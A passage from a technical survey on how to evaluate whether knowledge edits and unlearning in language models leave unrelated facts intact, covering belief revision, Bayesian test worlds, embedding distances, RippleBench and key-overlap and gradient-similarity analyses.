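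Asking both models about the fair before the edit would not reveal this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives an example in which Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as separate beliefs, whereas Bob believes that she will vote for it if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob does not. Similarly, one model may have learned the fair's location from accounts of the fair, while another inferred it from the location of the tower.

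The standard theory of belief revision, called AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, cannot determine which of them is right. It requires an agent to accept the new statement, remain consistent and give up as few beliefs as possible. Often the agent could give up any of several equally small sets of beliefs, and choosing among them requires something besides logic, such as the deduction anchor that Liu and colleagues use. This also happens with ordinary edits. Hase and colleagues ask where the UK prime minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street, and find several options with little reason to prefer one over another.

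An edit can fit more than one alternative world. If the capital of France is changed to Lyon, France could have moved its capital last year or had it in Lyon since the Middle Ages, and these histories would probably differ on where the French kings held court. Some recent work still assumes a single alternative world. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) holds that this same edit should produce one "coherent counterfactual world" across all related questions.

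### Asking people how far a credence should move

A benchmark builder could ask people to estimate the probabilities. Hase and colleagues expect this to be difficult because many questions need expertise, experts can reasonably disagree, and people are often poor at putting numbers on uncertain matters. Combining the answers is also a problem. If five annotators imagine that engineers moved the tower and assign a 95% probability to a Paris fair, while five others imagine that it always stood in Rome and assign 5%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes.

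Some datasets record graded judgements. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes UNLI, which contains people's estimates of how probable a hypothesis is given a premise, and δ-NLI, which adds a sentence that strengthens or weakens the hypothesis. With δ-NLI, a scorer can check only whether a model's probability moved in the right direction. Direction is much easier to annotate than size. Most people would agree that putting the tower in Rome makes a Paris fair less likely, if it makes any difference at all. But a protected set needs facts whose probability should not change, and a judgement of direction doesn't show whether a very small decrease matters.

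How much a probability should change also depends on the source of the new information. *Hearsay or Fact?* compares presenting information as something the model has learned with presenting it as something that someone said. Hearsay normally deserves less weight, but edit requests usually don't give a source.

### Protecting only facts on which reasonable agents agree

One reply to the argument is to drop the disputed facts. A *prior* is an agent's set of credences before it learns something new. The evaluator chooses a set of reasonable priors and protects a fact only if the edit hardly moves it under any of them:

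protect C if |P(C | E) − P(C)| ≤ ε for every reasonable prior P

The tolerance ε, perhaps 0.01, is necessary because facts are rarely exactly independent. Someone who learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome has a slight reason to doubt other things they have read about Paris, including the location of the Louvre.

Gold's symbol and the tower's height should pass this test, while the fair and the tower's country fail. The list is shorter than one based on entailment, but it can still be demanding because editors often damage unconnected facts about the edited subject, as the FINE-KED results showed.

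However, the list excludes facts that an edit should affect moderately, so it can't show whether the editor changed them too much. The list also shrinks as edits become stranger. If the moon were made of cheese, as in another example from Hase and colleagues, much of the history of the solar system would be in doubt.

Belief revision theorists have looked for a rule that needs no probabilities. Parikh, in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, proposes that if an agent's beliefs can be divided into compartments with no shared vocabulary, new information should affect only the compartments it concerns. He added this requirement because he found the AGM rules too liberal about relevance (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2019). Kourousias and Makinson (2007), in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change*, note that standard AGM revision can violate it.

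Even this rule gives different lists for different agents. An agent that believes the fair took place wherever the tower stood can't put the two in separate compartments, because that belief links them. An agent without that belief may be able to.

### A world with known probabilities

As another solution, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate how much each credence should change, then trained a model only on text about that world.

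They took subjects, relations and objects from Wikidata and made some relations depend on others. A person's citizenship depends on their place of birth, and their occupation on where they studied. The other pairs link a player's position to their team, a sport to a time zone, and a subject's type to its country. They picked pairs of relations that often occur together in Wikidata, which would explain the odd link between sports and time zones.

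1. Select 100,000 facts and write ten short sentences for each, with at least six giving the main answer and the rest allowed to give others. For the roughly 20% of facts that depend on another fact, draw the answers from those common among subjects with the same background, such as people from the same school.
2. Add sentences that call statements true or false or combine them with "and", "or" and "not". The result is a corpus of 204 million tokens.
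3. Train a model with 83 million parameters on this corpus from scratch, going through it five times. The trained model recalled more than 90% of the facts.
4. Fit a Bayesian model to the same corpus, to serve as the rational agent.
5. Generate 5,000 test cases, give each edit to both models, and compare their probabilities.

The Bayesian model works mainly by counting. If nₒ is the number of sentences that give object o for a subject and relation, then

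P(o) = (1 + nₒ) / sum of (1 + n) over all possible objects

With only two possible universities, one named in eight sentences and the other in two, the first would get 9/12, or 75%. For a dependent fact, the model averages over the possible values of the fact it depends on:

P(occupation) = sum over schools of P(occupation | school) × P(school)

An edit adds just enough observations to raise the probability of the new answer to at least 95%. Suppose an edit raises the probability that a person graduated from a particular architecture school to 95%, and that 70% of the school's graduates are architects, compared with 5% of other people. The probability that the person is an architect should then be 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 67%. The test also specifies how strong the new evidence is, because each edit has a stated weight.

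Hase and colleagues edited the language model with a very small LoRA update, which they describe as extremely similar to ROME in this setting. The table shows how often the language model's answer matched the Bayesian model's, and the average gap between their probabilities, before and after editing. The last two columns cover only edits that should change the answer to the dependent question.

| Fact tested | Matches, all edits | Gap, all edits | Matches, dependent answer should change | Gap, dependent answer should change |
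|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 96 → 100% | 0.23 → 0.05 | 90 → 100% | 0.20 → 0.04 |
| Same subject, dependent relation | 93 → 76% | 0.24 → 0.27 | 97 → 1% | 0.34 → 0.59 |
| Other subject, edited relation | 92 → 91% | 0.24 → 0.23 | 91 → 90% | 0.21 → 0.20 |
| Other subject, dependent relation | 92 → 92% | 0.24 → 0.24 | 98 → 98% | 0.34 → 0.34 |

When the dependent answer should have changed, the model got it right only 1% of the time. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's place of education to a university in San Salvador. Her most likely occupation in this world should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's answer did not change accordingly. The model also failed to affirm that the new fact "is true", although it gave the new university a high probability when completing the original sentence.

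The 1% alone does not show whether the model kept its old answers or switched to other wrong ones. If it kept them, it would have scored nearly full marks for locality on a benchmark that required occupations to stay unchanged.

There is only limited evidence that editing leaves the independent facts almost unchanged. Those facts all concern other subjects, so the results don't show whether an edit to someone's education disturbed an unconnected fact about the same person. The average gap between the model's credences and the Bayesian ones can also stay at 0.24 while individual probabilities change, if some move towards the right value and others away from it. And because the gap was 0.24 before any editing, the model's credences were already far from the Bayesian ones.

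### From the artificial world to pretrained models

Whoever builds the world chooses its priors, so it can't show what priors a model trained on ordinary text has. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models are possible, such as one that had to infer the dependencies or one that assumed similar universities produce similar careers. Each would set somewhat different targets for the same edits.

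Their targets also give a person's education unusual weight. In the artificial world, the occupation in each sentence about a dependent occupation is drawn anew from the occupations of people who went to the same school. The Bayesian model therefore treats those sentences as evidence about the school's graduates in general and has no separate evidence about the individual. In real life, film credits show that someone is a producer wherever she studied, so new information about where she studied should hardly change that belief. Some of the failure to update occupations might therefore be reasonable in a model with ordinary knowledge.

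The model was also very small, and Hase and colleagues note that it lacked basic logical abilities that larger models have. They tested only one editing method, so their results can't be used to rank methods. Their experiment shows that an evaluator can measure both missing and excessive changes when the right credences are known, but the gaps may differ in size in pretrained models.

### Using each model's own probabilities

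Even if no single list suits every model, an evaluator could make a separate list for each one. The evaluator could ask the unedited model about a fact, ask again with the edited statement in the prompt, and add the fact to the list if its probability stays nearly the same. Hase and colleagues describe a related approach by Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson (2023), who compared a model's probabilities after new information with its own earlier ones.

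This would take the model's background beliefs into account without anyone having to list them, but it is unclear which number is the model's credence. Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 80%, or by giving a probability of 100% to a sentence that states 80% confidence in the answer. An edit may change one of these probabilities without changing the other.

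The method also assumes that models revise their beliefs well when they read new information, but the evidence for this is poor. *AGM-Bench* tested seven models, including the now-dated o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 2,400 invented reasoning problems. The models usually accepted the new information and stayed consistent, but they often changed more than necessary, giving up unrelated beliefs. If a model wrongly abandons a belief when it reads the edited statement, the evaluator would leave that belief out of the protected set, and the score would miss any damage the edit did to it.

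Models can also fail to change answers that should change. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) gave small models a set of premises, changed one, and asked the same question again. When a correct answer needed to change, Qwen3-4B kept the old one 60% of the time, though it never changed an answer because of an irrelevant addition. Phi-4-mini kept outdated answers 20% of the time and changed 10% of those that should have stayed the same. With only 20 problems per model, these rates are rough.

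It might eventually be possible to give a trained model known priors. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) inserted a chosen belief into a model's internal states and checked whether the model's recommendation changed to match. The recommendation changed only partly as the belief implied, though a random change of the same size to those states had almost no effect. An evaluator would still need to test such a model on factual edits before using its priors to choose a protected set.

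### When the answer stays but its support changes

Even when an unrelated fact keeps its probability, an edit can change how the model responds to evidence about it. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested this on unedited facts by giving the model an outside document that conflicted with its memory. After a series of edits, models could keep their accuracy while becoming worse at judging which documents to trust. The study found that AlphaEdit's performance on standard locality tests did not guarantee that this judgment would remain stable.

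In the notation above, P(C) stays the same but P(C | D) changes, where D is the document's content. Suppose a model still places the Louvre in Paris after the Rome edit, but now answers "London" when given any web page that places it there. An ordinary locality question would not detect the change. An evaluator could detect it by asking about each protected fact with no document, with a reliable one and with an unreliable one, and comparing the edited model with the original in each case.

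## Facts that are far away in an embedding of their text

Working out whether an edit implies a fact, or changes its probability, takes human judgment or a carefully built model of the world, and neither is practical for hundreds of thousands of facts. It is easier to measure how similar two texts are. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings. An evaluator can then call a fact unrelated if its embedding is far from the edit's.

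### Cosine similarity

One can picture each list as an arrow, or vector. *Cosine similarity* measures how nearly two vectors a and b point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, and |a| is the length of a. The similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but an example with invented values needs only two.

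| Text | Embedding | Dot product with the edit | Cosine similarity to the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of the Eiffel Tower (the edit) | (4, 3) | 25 | 1.00 |
| City of the Louvre | (3, 4) | 24 | 0.96 |
| Chemical symbol for gold | (−3, 4) | 0 | 0.00 |

If the Louvre's vector were twice as long, at (6, 8), its dot product with the edit would be 48, higher than the edit's dot product with itself, which is 25. The cosine similarity between the two would still be 0.96.

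*Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) compared 500 embedded edits with one another and found that cosine similarity separated exact matches from merely similar edits much more clearly than the dot product did. The separation was clearest when the embedded text contained only the subject and relation instead of a whole sentence.

Some evaluators choose facts whose text has low similarity to the edit's, because the edit almost certainly shouldn't change them. Others choose facts with high similarity that are still outside the edit's scope, because an editor is more likely to change these by mistake. For the Rome edit, the first group would choose the chemical symbol for gold, and the second would choose the city where the Louvre is.

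Testing on distant facts misses narrow damage, as testing on random questions does. Distant facts are a slightly safer choice, though, because selecting by distance will almost certainly exclude the tower's country.

### Close questions as hard tests

Mitchell and colleagues used embeddings to find difficult out-of-scope questions, or *hard negatives*, for SERAC and other editors. They ranked questions by cosine similarity to the edit, using a small public embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They skipped the 50 closest questions, which might be rewordings of the edit, and sampled from the next 50.

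One edit changes the class of the warship USS Lawrence. A hard negative for this kind of edit is a question about the class of another ship, USS Sumner, whereas a random question is about which continent Mount Whillans is on.

The table gives the percentage of out-of-scope answers that changed after ten simultaneous edits to a T5 model with 770 million parameters. "Lookup" stores an internal vector for each edited question and returns the new answer whenever another question's vector is close enough.

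| Editor | Random questions | Test with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.4 | 10.9 |
| Lookup | 5.1 | 13.2 |
| MEND | 18.7 | 25.5 |
| SERAC | 0.9 | 2.8 |

The harder test roughly doubled the damage recorded for fine-tuning and tripled it for SERAC, but the ranking of the editors hardly changed. The effect of close questions may be larger than this, because the harder test seems to include some easy questions. SERAC also had an advantage, because its classifier was trained on out-of-scope questions chosen the same way as those in the test.

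Skipping exactly 50 questions is a crude way to remove those that should change. If an edit has only three rewordings in the dataset, the rule discards 47 other questions, including the closest unrelated ones. If it has 80, 30 of them are wrongly counted as negatives. The rule also doesn't account for implications, so a question about which country the tower is in could become a hard negative for the Rome edit.

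Comparing separate embeddings can also miss small but decisive differences. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of two statements about US coronavirus deaths, one saying 105,000 and the other 111,000. In their fact-checking test, a version of SERAC that compared embeddings changed 24.7% of out-of-scope answers, while a version that processed the edit and the new statement together changed only 7.4%.

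Which questions a classifier labels as relevant to an edit also depends on the unrelated questions in its training data. SERAC did badly on questions about other properties of the edited subject, but *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* reports that adding negative examples to SERAC's training raised the share of preserved answers from 33.1% to 63.4%.

### When similar wording outweighs similar meaning

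Two texts can have similar embeddings because they share words, even if they are about different things. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024) calls this *lexical bias*. Suppose an edit changes the answer to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The prompt "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" is about the same fact, but the embedding of "The twin city of Portsmouth is" may be closer to that of the edited prompt because the wording is almost the same.

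To measure the problem, they took 500 edits from CounterFact and paired each with a paraphrase and an unrelated prompt that shared many of the edit's words. The unrelated prompt was closer to the edit than the paraphrase was 46% of the time for T5-small, 10% for GPT-2 XL and 11% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures come from the models' own internal vectors at an early layer, and the bias was generally worse in the middle layers. The figures may not apply to a separate embedding model such as all-MiniLM.

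Lexical bias is a problem for editors that store edits outside the model and apply them to any prompt within a set distance. As with SAKE, these editors miss paraphrases if the distance is too small and apply edits to unrelated questions if it is too large. GRACE, one such editor, preserved 99.7% of the protected CounterFact answers on Llama 2 but gave the new answer to only 0.2% of paraphrases, so its high locality score is mostly due to hardly ever applying the edit.

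Rizwan and colleagues built PENME, an editor that passes the internal vectors through a small network trained to move paraphrases closer to the edit and unrelated prompts farther away. On Llama 2, PENME preserved 86.9% of the protected answers and gave the new answer to 90.6% of paraphrases. The network had trained on some of each edit's unrelated prompts, so the remaining ones were a fairly easy test. When the network had trained only on other edits, PENME still preserved 87.1% of the protected answers but gave the new answer to only 81.8% of paraphrases.

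Wording also makes CounterFact harder than zsRE for such editors. The table shows *Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

| Pair of prompts | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Edit and paraphrase | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Edit and protected question | 0.09 | 0.43 |

In zsRE, an editor could separate most paraphrases from protected questions just by counting the words they share with the edit, so a high zsRE score is weak evidence that a memory-based editor matches questions by meaning. In CounterFact, by contrast, the protected questions share slightly more words with the edit than the paraphrases do. Shared words may matter less for editors that change weights, since in FACTPROP similar names were practically useless for predicting which facts a fine-tuned model would get wrong.

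An evaluator can test wording and meaning separately. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) does this for *unlearning*, which trains a model to lose chosen knowledge. One group of its protected questions ranges in meaning from the target entity to distant topics. Another copies the form of the questions about the target but uses unrelated entities, such as Usain Bolt in a question about a race. The test showed that models had forgotten much more than they should, although they had seemed to retain knowledge well in an earlier evaluation that used their own training questions.

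### Virtual neighbours

A protected set can consist of artificial inputs instead of real questions. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) created 6,000 "virtual" neighbours from CounterFact by adding random noise to the model's input vectors for an edit prompt's subject, its relation or the whole prompt. It then measured the cosine similarity between the model's final internal vectors before and after editing.

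They report that editors with strong CounterFact results do substantially worse on this test. On GPT-2 XL, for example, AlphaEdit scored 70.1 on CounterFact's neighbourhood facts and 67.7 on the virtual ones, where the unedited model scores 100 by definition. But we can't compare these two scores directly, because the second is a cosine similarity of 0.677, not the percentage of facts that survived. The five existing editors they tested on GPT-2 XL finished in the same order on both tests, which suggests that the virtual neighbours added little to the comparison between methods.

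It is also unclear whether the model's output should stay the same on these inputs. With little noise, the input is almost identical to the edit prompt, so a successful edit should change the output. With a lot of noise, the input may not express any fact. In both cases, the test gives the highest score to an editor that changes nothing.

### RippleBench and the distance curve

Instead of choosing close or distant facts, an evaluator can test both and plot the damage against distance. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, define side effects as a curve of this kind. For a topic c′, the damage is

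damage(c′) = original model's accuracy on c′ − altered model's accuracy on c′

The *ripple effect* at distance x is the average damage over all topics at that distance from the target. Distance can mean cosine similarity, the number of links in a graph or a topic's position in a list of search results.

RippleBench tests the removal of whole topics through unlearning, not edits to single facts. Successful unlearning should sharply reduce accuracy on facts near the target and hardly affect it on distant ones. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should leave accuracy almost unchanged even on the nearest facts, except those that the edit implies.

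Their main dataset starts from 1,273 existing test questions about hazardous biology. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, does the writing.

1. Extract the main topic of each question, which gives 584 distinct topics.
2. Embed every article in the English Wikipedia with the model bge-base-en, and retrieve the 1,000 articles closest to each topic.
3. Extract about five to ten facts from each article and turn them into five multiple-choice questions.
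4. Test the original and altered models on the questions, and average the damage at each distance.

The result is 352,961 different questions, with at least 2,600 at almost every position in the ranking. That is enough to draw a detailed curve, which would be very hard with questions written by hand.

### Eight unlearning methods

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All eight reduced accuracy most on topics near the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. It recovered smoothly with ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge. TAR and GradDiff caused large losses at every distance, while RR and PB&J left accuracy on distant topics close to the original model's. Earlier evaluations checked for side effects with MMLU and reported only minimal losses for the same methods.

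Other unlearning research suggests that closeness matters. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) estimated how difficult it was to remove some answers while keeping others, and its difficulty score was about 50% higher when the two groups had similar meanings.

Articles beyond position 500 have essentially nothing to do with the target, so the far end of the curve can serve as the baseline that FACTPROP lacked.

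However, RippleBench can count the same article as close to one of its 584 topics and far from another, and each question appears at nearly eight distances on average. The unlearned models had lost the whole subject at once, rather than one topic at a time. An article 800 places from one target may therefore be damaged because it is three places from another, and the average will count that damage at both distances. Rinberg and colleagues mention that one could count each article only at its smallest distance. This would give a better estimate of how far the damage spreads.

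The models also lost much more accuracy on the original 1,273 questions than on questions about their immediate neighbours. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the methods suppress particular wordings instead of the underlying concepts. Words with several meanings may also contribute by putting irrelevant articles near the target. The gap looks larger when they plot accuracy against rank than against cosine similarity.

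ELM was also tested on Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and a compressed version of Yi 34B. Its curves had nearly the same shape and size in all four model families, which suggests that the curve depends mainly on the unlearning method. But RMU was the only other method tested on any of the additional models, and it was tested on just one. We don't know whether the curves for the other six methods would be equally stable.

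The results also depend on when training stops. As unlearning went on, RMU's accuracy fell steadily, while ELM's dropped early and then partly recovered. Two evaluators who tested the same method at different stages could therefore report rather different curves.

The correct answer is B or C in 82% of the questions, a flaw that could affect the results. Rinberg and colleagues argue that it does not affect the comparison, because the original and altered models answer the same questions. That is true only if unlearning doesn't change a model's bias toward certain letters. A broken model would score 44% if it always answered C, but only 8% if it always answered D.

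### Do people agree with the distances?

Rinberg and colleagues showed people a topic and two of its neighbours from different parts of the ranking, and asked which neighbour was more closely related to the topic. One set of topics came from the biology dataset and the other from common school subjects.

When one neighbour was among the ten closest and the other was distant, people agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time. When both were far away, for example at positions 100–250 and 500–1,000, they agreed with it no more often than chance. Over all pairs, they chose the neighbour that the ranking placed closer 62% of the time for biology and 43% for school subjects. Many of the remaining answers were "equally related" or "I don't know", and only 15% to 17% contradicted the ranking.

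The ranking therefore seems good enough to separate close topics from distant ones, but not to order the distant ones. A small difference in damage between positions 300 and 600 would not show that damage fades with distance. Each pair of distance ranges had only about 50 answers, so the percentages for particular pairs are rough.

An evaluator should check whether a distance measure predicts damage as well as whether it agrees with people's judgments, because a model might connect topics that people consider unrelated. Even a measure that reflects real connections may fail to predict damage. *PrivUn* (2026) removed individuals' private data from models and checked whether the models also forgot the people with whom those individuals had exchanged emails. Forgetting correlated with how similarly the data affected the model's weights during training, but it did not follow the email connections.

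In another part of the human study, people answered 71% to 76% of the questions correctly when they could see the extracted facts and 46% to 48% without them. Their accuracy changed little with distance from the target, so easier questions are unlikely to explain the recovery in the accuracy curves far from it.

### Ranks, similarities and words with several senses

The rank at which articles stop being related to a subject depends on how many articles cover it. Wikipedia has so many articles related to influenza that the one at position 400 may still be relevant. For the Hadza people of Tanzania, articles may be off the subject by position 50. A rule that protects everything beyond position 100 would include related facts for influenza and exclude unrelated ones for the Hadza.

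Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it does not depend on the number of other articles. But a similarity of 0.7 could indicate a close connection in one embedding model and a weak one in another, so an evaluator who changes models would have to choose a new cut-off, perhaps by asking people to judge a sample of pairs.

Words with several senses can put unrelated topics next to each other. In RippleBench, the nearest neighbour of the herbicide Agent Orange is an album of the same name, and its seven nearest include blood oranges and the colour orange. If unlearning leaves the album untouched, the curve will understate the damage close to the herbicide. If an evaluator counts only distant facts as unrelated, the test will also leave out unrelated facts that share a name with the edited subject.

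Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Rinberg and colleagues repeated their selection with a second embedding model. The curves were stable across four model families, but the distances always came from bge-base-en, so this stability does not show whether a different embedding model would change the curves. One could embed the same articles with several models and check how many of the 100 nearest neighbours they have in common. If the lists differed a lot but the curves were similar, the choice of embedding model would matter less.

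### The tower's height and its country

Even a perfect measure of similarity wouldn't identify which facts an edit should change. "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" and "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?" are both close to a question about the tower's city, but only the country should change after the Rome edit. A cut-off that leaves both questions out of the protected set misses damage to the model's answer about height, and one that includes both penalises a correct change to its answer about the country.

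The country question is probably closer to the edit than the height question, since cities and countries are both locations. A cut-off between them would then correctly count only the height as unrelated. But the same cut-off might also exclude the Louvre's city, which should not change even though it is close to the edit. The tallest structure in Paris causes the opposite problem, because its answer should change although the question may be far from the edit.

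Similarity is more useful for finding candidate facts than for deciding which of them an edit should leave unchanged. An evaluator could retrieve facts at many distances from the edit, use rules or human judgment to remove those that the edit should change, and plot the damage to the rest. The tower's height and the Louvre's city would then count as close facts that should stay the same, and the tower's country would go into a separate test of whether the edit had spread correctly.

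## Facts the model stores with different internal representations

An evaluator can call two facts unrelated if the model being edited represents them differently. An edit changes that model's weights, which may store two facts in similar ways even when a separate embedding model rates their texts as dissimilar. For locate-then-edit methods, a formula gives how much an edit disturbs any other fact, at least at the edited layer.

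### How far an edit shifts another fact

As in the earlier formula for ROME, W is the weight matrix the editor changes, k is the vector that represents the edited subject (its *key*), and v is the output that makes the model give the new answer. The gap r = v − Wk is the *residual*. In this section, r does not stand for a relation.

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu and colleagues write many of these methods as variants of one problem. For a single edit, the editor looks for the change Δ that minimises

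|(W + Δ)k − v|² + λ × sum of |Δkⱼ|² over the keys kⱼ of other facts

The first term is the error on the new fact. The second penalises changes to the output for a sample of other facts, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Let C be λ times the sum of kⱼkⱼᵀ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ(kkᵀ + C) = rkᵀ

Multiplying kᵀC⁻¹ by the bracket gives (1 + kᵀC⁻¹k)kᵀ, so the solution is

Δ = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (1 + kᵀC⁻¹k)

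For another fact with key k′, the layer's output therefore moves by

Δk′ = r × (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (1 + kᵀC⁻¹k)

This example uses keys with two numbers, though real keys contain thousands. Let C be 0.1 times the identity matrix, so that C⁻¹ multiplies every vector by 10, and let the edited fact have the key (1, 0).

| Fact | Key | kᵀC⁻¹ times this key | Shift in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | (1, 0) | 10 | 10/11, or 0.91r |
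| Fact with an overlapping key | (0.6, 0.8) | 6 | 6/11, or 0.55r |
| Fact with an orthogonal key | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The edited fact moves slightly less than the full shift because the editor balances the two terms. ROME requires the full shift, which removes the 1 from the denominator and gives the earlier formula. Under ROME, the first two facts would therefore move by r and 0.6r.

A heavier penalty does not make the edit more selective. If C were ten times larger, the edited fact would move by 0.50r and the overlapping fact by 0.30r. Both shifts would be smaller, but the second would still be 60% of the first.

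The shape of C affects how much an edit changes other facts. Suppose the edited fact has the key (3, 1, 0) and another fact has the key (3, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.9 because both have a large first number. If nearly all keys share that feature, C will be large in that direction. With 9, 0.1 and 0.1 on the diagonal of C, the edited fact moves by 0.92r and the other by only 0.08r. An evaluator who compared the raw vectors would greatly overestimate the edit's effect on the other fact.

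### Prompts that begin with the same subject

Most large language models are *causal*, meaning the internal state at each word depends only on the text up to that word. The prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower has a height of" are identical up to "Tower", so they have identical internal states there. ROME and MEMIT take their keys at the subject's last token, so both prompts have the same key. The output at "Tower" therefore moves by 0.91r for both, and no choice of C can make the two shifts differ.

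The same shift can damage some facts more than others, because later layers combine the output at "Tower" with the rest of the prompt. The editor chose v to produce "Rome" after the city prompt, and the model's answer to the height prompt may depend on parts of the vector that hardly changed.

The subject's key also depends on the wording of the question. "The height of the Eiffel Tower is" puts other words before the subject, so its key at "Tower" will be somewhat different. To handle this, editing methods usually place various prefixes before the subject and average the resulting keys, as *SUIT* describes. The averaged key should overlap strongly with the subject's key in most prompts, without matching any exactly.

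Duan and colleagues found with S²RKE that edits to one subject conflict, and this conflict appears with very few edits. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) reports that MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply at two simultaneous edits to one subject and fell below 50% at ten, while otherwise identical edits to different subjects caused almost no drop.

### Different subjects with overlapping keys

A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand keys at right angles to one another, and a model stores far more facts than that. It fits in the extra keys by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which is called *superposition*. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Knowledge in Superposition* that superposition is the fundamental reason models break down after long series of edits.

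They selected 128 CounterFact facts that all their models could complete, and calculated ROME's version of the leak for every pair. They tested eleven models, from GPT-2 small to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and found overlaps in every layer they examined. Most overlaps were close to zero, but a few were very large. Larger models of the same family had more pairs close to zero. This tendency towards right angles was not visible when they compared raw vectors, without the correction by C, in two Llama models.

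Such a distribution would explain why random questions miss narrow damage, since a given edit barely shifts most facts but shifts a handful by nearly the full amount.

In the first layer of GPT-J, however, seven pairs have an overlap of 1.00, and the next highest is 0.13. Some of the seven concern the same or almost the same subject, such as Croatia and the Independent State of Croatia. Others pair the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky with the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and Windows 8.1 with Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues consider these facts closely related, and write that changing Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's to French.

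A simpler explanation is that the two subjects in each of the seven pairs end in the same letters. In GPT-J, the feed-forward part of each layer runs alongside attention instead of after it, so in the first layer it receives only the current token. Two names that end in the same token will have identical keys in that layer, whatever they refer to. Editors usually change later layers, where attention has added information from the rest of the name, so the keys for these pairs may overlap much less there.

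Hu and colleagues did not systematically test whether an edit does more damage to facts whose representations overlap more with that of the edited fact. When they repeatedly applied ROME to GPT-J, its confidence in unrelated facts gradually fell until it forgot them. Their formula adds up the leaks from all the edits to get the total shift in a fact, and they expect this total to grow in proportion to the number of edits. That holds if the leaks point in the same direction, but the overlaps they measured average about zero, so some leaks should cancel others. If each of 100 edits leaks 2% of a full shift, the total is two full shifts when the leaks all point the same way but only about 0.2 when their directions are random.

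### Gradient similarity

Key overlap applies only to editors that use keys. Gradients give a more general measure. The *gradient* of an answer's probability lists, for every weight in the model, how much a small increase in that weight would raise the probability. If an editor moves the weights a small distance ε along the gradient g of one answer, the probability of another answer with gradient g′ changes by about

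ε × (g · g′)

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, define GradSim as the cosine similarity between the gradients for the edited fact and a related fact. They calculate it before the edit, using the original answers. For an edit to Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship, for example, they compare the gradient for "United States" with the gradient for "English" as his language.

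For a single weight matrix, GradSim is closely related to key overlap. If only the output at the subject's last token matters, the gradient is the product of two vectors, the key k and a vector u giving the direction in which the output should move to make the answer more likely. The similarity is then

cosine(g, g′) = cosine(k, k′) × cosine(u, u′)

Facts about the tower's city and height can have low gradient similarity even when their keys are identical, because the two answers depend on different directions of the output. Gradients can therefore distinguish facts about the same subject that keys cannot.

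Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, editing them with ROME and MEMIT. On RippleEdits questions whose answers should change, they measured how often the edited model gave the right new answer in 50 attempts and how much more probable that answer had become. The correlation with GradSim was as high as 0.85. But the points fell into two clusters, probably successful and unsuccessful edits, and the gap between two clusters can produce a strong correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either one.

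High gradient similarity also predicted some unwanted changes. After an edit making DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar. When asked about his language, the models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and the wrong answer had the higher gradient similarity to the edit.

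The most important result for locality, though, is that Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in probability on preservation and relation specificity, the two RippleEdits tests where answers should stay the same. They take this as confirmation that GradSim is specific to facts that should change. But an editing method cannot distinguish those facts from the ones that should stay the same, and the approximation above applies to both. It may fail here because ROME and MEMIT do not take small steps along the gradient. These experiments support GradSim as a predictor of propagation but give no evidence that it predicts damage.

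### Similar facts after one edit and after fifty

In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) took about 30,000 facts from a large knowledge graph, edited GPT-2 XL, and measured the change in perplexity on the remaining facts. A rise in perplexity means the model has become worse at predicting the text of those facts.

One grouping of the facts used links in the knowledge graph, and the other linked facts with similar embeddings. The table gives the average change in perplexity after ROME edits to closely connected facts.

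| Number of edits | Links based on | One link from the edit | Not connected to the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knowledge graph | −2.20 | 4.69 |
| 1 | Similarity | 1.05 | −0.96 |
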